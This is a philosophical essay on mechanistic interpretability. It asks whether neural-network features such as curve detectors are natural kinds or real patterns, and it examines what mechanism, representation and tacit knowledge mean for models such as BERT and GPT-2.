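Classifying things by similarity is like looking for extensional structure, because both involve comparing things without intervening on them. Boyd's and Khalidi's kinds resemble causal structure, and Lewis's perfectly natural properties resemble primitives. These resemblances are only partial, so it would be a mistake to carry over conclusions from one to the other.

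For Lewis, the same properties account for resemblance, causal powers and complete description. We can't assume that the same is true of neural networks. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on tasks that required both an easy property and a hard one, and the easy property had far more influence on similarity.

Lewis's vocabulary is also meant for the whole world, whereas the primitives of a network depend partly on what we want to describe. Even with a complete list of the basic properties of physics, we would not know which directions in a layer to treat as variables. If we instead counted a property as more natural the more simply we could define it from the network's units, rotating a layer would change which properties are natural. This would happen even if we adjusted the next layer's weights to keep the network's outputs the same.

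A kind doesn't have to be primitive, either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as units that can't be separated into simpler factors, and compares them to the cells of an organism. But cells have many parts, and biologists treat them as fundamental because so much is true of cells in general. That makes cells a very good kind in Khalidi's sense, though not a primitive. The comparison is therefore a better argument for treating features as kinds than for treating them as indivisible. Conversely, ReLU is a primitive operation of many networks, but knowing that a unit uses it barely helps us predict what the unit responds to.

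### Curve detectors as a test case

Asking whether a feature is a natural kind raises two questions, which Magnus (2018) separates in *Taxonomy, ontology, and natural kinds*. The first is what distinguishes a kind from an arbitrary class, and the second is what sort of thing realises it. Joshi and colleagues list four things that researchers may mean by a feature: a single neuron, a direction, a latent in a sparse autoencoder, or a node in a circuit. These are answers to the second question, so the category could still be arbitrary whichever one we choose.

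*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends turning to the philosophy of representation for help with features. Theories of natural kinds might help too, although they were developed for other purposes. The application that follows is my own and concerns the curve detector, a unit in an image network that responds to curved edges. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that curve detectors seem to appear reliably in sufficiently sophisticated vision models. It considers defining a feature as a property of the input to which a large enough network will reliably devote a neuron.

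The first question is whether "curve" is the right name for the images that activate a particular unit. Suppose every curve in our test images was dark on a light background. The unit's activations then fit both "curve" and "dark curve on a light background", and we can decide between them by testing a few light curves on dark backgrounds. But no number of tests will rule out every alternative of this sort, such as "a curve if the image is in our test set, and a corner if it isn't".

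Locke's chemist couldn't be sure that the next sample of gold would have the same hidden structure as the last, but we know that the network uses the same weights on every image. Its input contains no information about whether a researcher has already tested the image, so the unit can treat tested and untested images differently only if their pixels differ. This rules out the contrived hypothesis about corners, unless the test images look different from the others. If we tested only photographs, for instance, we still wouldn't know what the unit does with drawings.

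Whether "curve detector" is a good category for units across many networks is a separate question. Those networks have different weights, so Locke's problem arises again. Boyd would look for a cluster of properties and something that holds them together. Suppose that units which respond to curves usually receive input from units for short edges and send output to units for larger shapes. This could plausibly be because training rewards networks for recognising outlines, and outlines are easy to build from short edges. If so, we can expect to find the same connections in an unexamined network whose task also rewards recognising outlines.

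Where the examples come from affects how well they support prediction. If ten networks are fine-tuned versions of one original, their curve detectors may be alike only because they are copies. Similar curve detectors in ten separately trained networks would be better evidence that the category will apply to a new network.

Khalidi's account adds a test of the detectors' effects. A curve detector is a well-connected node if changing its activation makes many later units respond in ways we can predict. If no later layer uses the detector, we may still be able to predict that new networks will have one, but knowing that a unit is a curve detector will tell us little else about how the network behaves.

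Lewis's account is the hardest to apply, because we would have to choose the basic vocabulary ourselves. If a network has one unit for curves and another for corners, "curve" is simple to define from its units and "curve plus corner" is a mixture. If another network has the same layer rotated by 45 degrees, the reverse is true. If we preferred "curve" because more networks have a unit for it, we would be relying on evidence about what training produces, which is the kind of cause Boyd would have looked for anyway.

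Hacking (2007) argues in *Natural Kinds* that some classifications are more natural than others but that there is no such thing as a natural kind. He argues that philosophers have produced a series of incompatible analyses for unrelated projects. We could accept this and lose very little of what we want to know about curve detectors. Someone who wants to edit one network needs a category that predicts the effects of changing its units, whether or not any other network has them. Reusing the findings on a new network requires a category that holds up across training runs, though we might accept a few exceptions in return.

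## Real patterns, mechanisms and representation

A description of one network can be useful even if its categories aren't natural kinds, but we can still ask whether what it describes is real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked this about beliefs. We predict what people will do by attributing beliefs to them, and philosophers tended to think that beliefs must either be as real as viruses or not exist.

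Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but physicists rely on it. He also defined his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. It is just as precise, but nobody has any use for it. Every direction in a layer's activations is precisely defined too, so we need another way to tell which directions are useful.

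### Patterns as short descriptions

Dennett's test uses an image of 900 dots, arranged in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produces five black bars. A program then changes some of the dots at random. We can describe the result by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by stating the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions. On Dennett's account, the data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the complete list, even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

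Suppose nine dots are the wrong colour. It takes about 10 bits to pick out one dot from 900, so the exceptions take about 90 bits, and the rule adds a few dozen more. If 225 dots are wrong, listing them this way takes 2,250 bits, which is much worse than the complete list. But a code designed for a share *p* of wrong dots needs only about

900 × (−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*))

bits, which is about 730 when *p* is a quarter. The bars are therefore still a real pattern, although the first code we tried would have missed it. When half the dots are wrong, the formula gives 900 and the pattern has gone.

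Dennett argues that we can't make an image easier to describe just by giving it a short name, because a system of names has to cover all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible images, and so the names would need up to 900 bits. A similar argument applies to the alignment map that made a roundabout algorithm fit the two-unit network by giving each hidden state its own number. If we count the map as part of the description, we have to include either a table with an entry for every state or a procedure that computes the answers itself, and neither makes the network's activations any quicker to describe.

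Dennett also claimed that two rival patterns in the same data can both be real. Suppose one observer uses a simple rule that takes 30 bits to state and accepts 90 wrong dots, for a total of about 452 bits. Another uses a more complex rule that takes 190 bits and accepts 45 wrong dots, for a total of about 448. Both descriptions are about half as long as the complete list, but they disagree about which dots are noise and about what lies beyond the edge of the image. Dennett thought that two ways of attributing beliefs to the same person could differ like this, with no deeper fact that makes one of them right.

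### Whether patterns depend on the describer

An obvious objection is that this makes reality depend on who is describing it. Dennett accepted a loose link to observers, since a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised. People notice the bars at once because human vision is good at detecting edges. If we wrote the same 900 bits as a string of hexadecimal digits, most people would see only noise. But Dennett insisted that patterns exist even when we can't see them.

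The length of a description also depends on the language. In a language with a one-letter word for one particular noisy image, that image would have the shortest description of all. This is much the same problem as "grue". A theorem shows that switching between general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program. This hardly matters for large amounts of data, but a translation program could easily be longer than 900 bits.

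James Ladyman and Don Ross replied to the objection in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007) by keeping the link to compression and dropping the link to what human observers can notice. In their view, a real pattern must be projectible, which means that some physically possible computer could use it to predict something beyond the data it came from. They also require that no more economical pattern would support the same predictions.

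The lost sock centre fails this test, and so does a list of a network's answers to twenty pictures, because neither predicts anything new. The clock and the more abstract algorithm for modular addition can both pass, because each supports some predictions that the other doesn't. The test is a good answer to the objection that patterns exist only in the observer's mind. It doesn't settle which predictions we should care about, so a researcher who needs only a network's outputs may still choose a different real pattern from one who needs the effect of every swap.

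### What belongs to a mechanism

A short description can be accurate without identifying any causes. Philosophers who study mechanisms therefore ask which parts of a system produce its behaviour. Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) gives an influential answer called *mutual manipulability*. A part belongs to the mechanism for an activity if we can change the activity by changing the part and change the part by changing the activity. For example, damage to a rat's hippocampus makes it worse at finding its way through a maze, and putting the rat in a maze makes cells in its hippocampus fire.

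In a neural network, ablations and swaps test whether changing a part changes the activity. To test the other half of the condition, researchers can give the network a different input and record what happens to the part. (Critics object that we can't change a whole activity without changing some of its parts directly, so this second experiment is not a separate intervention.)

In the film-review example, neither unit belongs to the mechanism, because each meets only one of the two conditions. The disconnected unit responds to the review but doesn't affect the answer, and the dormant unit could affect the answer but doesn't respond to the review. However, the diagonal direction between them meets both conditions, because its reading changes with the review and changing that reading changes the answer.

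Craver also requires a component to be a part of the system, and in this example only that requirement can distinguish components from non-components. We can use anatomy to identify plausible parts of a brain, but every direction in a layer of activations is a candidate, so we can't use mutual manipulability to decide which directions to treat as parts.

Even with an agreed list of parts, we have to decide where a mechanism ends. Craver argued in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009) that this depends partly on what we want to explain. Suppose a language model is completing the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink. The parts that make a name likely at that point belong to the mechanism if we want to explain why the model produces a name at all, but they are background if we want to explain why it produces "Mary" rather than "John". We have to choose what to explain before experiments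 can show which parts affect it.

Boyd's account of natural kinds relies on mechanisms to hold a kind's properties together. If the boundaries of mechanisms depend partly on our interests, so do the boundaries of those kinds, which is awkward for his account.

### When a state represents something

A part of a mechanism doesn't have to represent anything. Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a representation, but Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that this usage is too loose to explain much. Geiger and colleagues adopt three stricter conditions (information, use and the possibility of error) from Harding's (2023) *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding describes them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

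In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. We can't test that explanation until we know what it means for a state of BERT to represent a word as a verb, and to do so wrongly.

Harding measures the information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* as

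I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before we see the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that always identifies the right one shows that no uncertainty remains, so the activations carry the whole bit. Even an imperfect probe can establish a minimum, because it can't extract information that isn't there.

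We test whether a system uses the information by removing it and checking whether the system does its task worse. This is hard because we don't know how the later layers read the information. Harding therefore requires an intervention that makes the property harder to read for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. She suggests that such probes should be small and linear, but leaves open exactly which ones qualify.

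The intervention must also leave other information unchanged. To choose "waves" in "The man with the children waves at us", a model needs the information that "man" is singular and that it is the subject. If removing the information about number also damaged the information about sentence structure, a wrong verb wouldn't show that the model had been using number.

The possibility of error is the most puzzling of the conditions because we can always build a network's mistake, such as treating two different shapes as a match, into the algorithm we attribute to it. Similarly, a white dot in a black bar of the striped image is a misprint only if we describe the image as a set of bars, because a list of all 900 dots contains no misprints. So we can call a state wrong only if we prefer a simpler description that doesn't fit it perfectly.

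We can't justify that preference just by counting bits. Suppose a network compares 10,000 pairs and gets one wrong. Identifying that pair takes about 13 bits, whether we call it an exception to the rule or write it into the rule.

Harding explains error in terms of the network's task. A state is incorrect if it leads later layers to process an input as though it had a property it lacks, which usually makes the network do its task worse. Geiger and colleagues mention another possibility, that a larger system treats the response as an error and tends to correct it. The simple algorithm would then be an ideal that these corrections move the network towards. Further training, for example, might remove the exception.

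On both answers, what counts as an error depends on a task or a process of correction. If the training labels had counted the odd pair as a match, training would have preserved the exception. Language models are a harder case because, as Harding notes, they go through several stages of training with different objectives. If a model completes a famous line with a popular misquotation, the state responsible could be correct for predicting text but incorrect for answering a question about the original.

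Some philosophers don't need a separate condition about error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes, because testing for use already involves switching a model's internal representations of true and false and checking what happens. Yetman's conditions don't mention error either. He counts a state as representing a feature if:

- it carries information about the feature;
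- the system can exploit that information;
- doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature;
- the state has a mechanistic role in that behaviour, in Craver's sense.

Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but its owner does nothing that depends on the ink, so the map represents only the streets. Yetman also denies that a representation must lead to success. Someone who always lines up the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map.

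That seems right, but it also shows why we might want Harding's condition. The owner could get lost because he misreads an accurate map or because he correctly reads a map with a misplaced street. To distinguish these failures, we need to be able to say that the map itself is wrong. The same applies to a model's mistakes, which may come from an error in an early state or from what the later layers do with that state.

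### Knowing a rule without representing it

Harding's conditions apply to activations, which change with the input. But a network's knowledge of a rule might lie in its weights, without any state that stands for the rule. This is closer to tacit knowledge in the sense that Davies developed from Evans's example. Davies sets three conditions for saying that a system tacitly knows a rule:

- **Semantic description:** we can describe the system's inputs and outputs as meaning something, and under that description they conform to the rule.
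- **Syntactic structure:** inputs that share the relevant part of their meaning also share some internal property that the system can respond to.
- **Causal systematicity:** the same underlying state or mechanism produces all the responses that the rule covers.

The thirteen-unit network is not causally systematic with respect to a general rule about sameness, because it has a separate mechanism for each pair. At most, it has tacit knowledge of two narrower rules.

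Davies doubted that networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge. Such a network might represent coffee with one pattern when the coffee is in a cup and another when it is in a jar. A single mechanism would then have no shared item to respond to.

Budding (2025) argues that language models can meet all three conditions because of their architecture. The embedding layer gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence, so sentences that share a word also share numbers the model can respond to. The later layers apply the same weights at every position, so one mechanism can handle the word wherever it appears.

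This makes tacit knowledge possible, but researchers still have to test causal systematicity for each rule or fact. Suppose they edit a model's weights so that its answers place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the model also recommends Roman hotels to people who want to see the tower, a common state probably causes both answers. But that state may not be the one the unedited model relied on. Such edits can work even on layers that don't seem to store the fact, so an edit could create a common cause instead of revealing one.

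### How philosophers of interpretability apply these ideas

Marcin Rabiza applies the mechanist approach to neural networks most directly. In his account, researchers break a network into components, work out what function each performs, and show how the components together produce the network's behaviour. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner similarly argue that interventions are a more promising way to understand networks than performance tests or probes.

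In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly thinks that researchers have not yet managed the last of Rabiza's steps. Kelly uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs it. He argues that none of three current pictures of language models describes the algorithm.

One view is that a language model just predicts the next word. Kelly accepts that this describes the training objective, but he compares it to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why rivers form the drainage systems they do. A second view treats the model as a collection of circuits. Researchers have traced the choice between "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 Small to 26 attention heads in seven groups, but a catalogue of such circuits is no more a theory of the model than a parts list is a theory of an engine.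 A third view treats the model as something like a mind. Kelly credits Millière and Buckner with showing that describing a system at a low level doesn't rule out describing it at other levels. But he thinks this view lacks a mechanism and doesn't easily explain why a model can solve a problem in one wording and fail in another.

Kelly proposes that language models are systems of *representational compression*, which preserve the statistical structure of human writing but lose the links between particular claims and their evidence. A model might therefore produce a perfectly formatted reference to a study that doesn't exist. This account is helpful in describing what the compression loses, but it doesn't specify which representations a model uses or what it does with them, so by Kelly's own standard it is not yet an account of the algorithm. He presents it as a candidate category that others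 might build a theory around.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, sets a stricter standard for explanations. They must be *ontic*, referring to real entities in the model, not just convenient idealisations. They must also concern the network itself, not the software around it, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has one underlying explanation of its behaviour on a given set of inputs. A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs.

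Requiring an explanation to be faithful to the network's activations rules out an algorithm that gets the right answers by different steps. But the network's complete list of weights would match every activation, and so would a translation of the network into rotated coordinates, so we can't choose between these descriptions by faithfulness alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations that compress what they explain, and they accept that the best one depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. For example, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has assumed that features are linear and rarely active.

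*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* rejects the idea of one true decomposition. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a single step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is the only real one. Feature splitting may therefore look like a failure only because researchers expect one correct level of detail. The paper recommends judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

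The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow different levels of precision for different purposes. Even if pluralism is right, some odd results from sparse autoencoders are still problems. Splitting a latent for a letter into capital and lowercase versions is harmless because it only changes the level of detail, but feature absorption makes a latent's label misleading.

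People might not be able to understand even a real and unique explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about *alien concepts*, which a network relies on but nobody could translate into human terms. They conjecture that few or none of these matter to how networks behave, and leave the argument for this to others. Dennett's criterion doesn't support the conjecture, because it allows for patterns that nobody will ever recognise. But a pattern isn't necessarily alien just because people fail to see it. The bars that we can't see in a string of hexadecimal digits are obvious when we arrange the same bits as dots. Nobody knows whether every important pattern in a network has a display that would make it just as clear.
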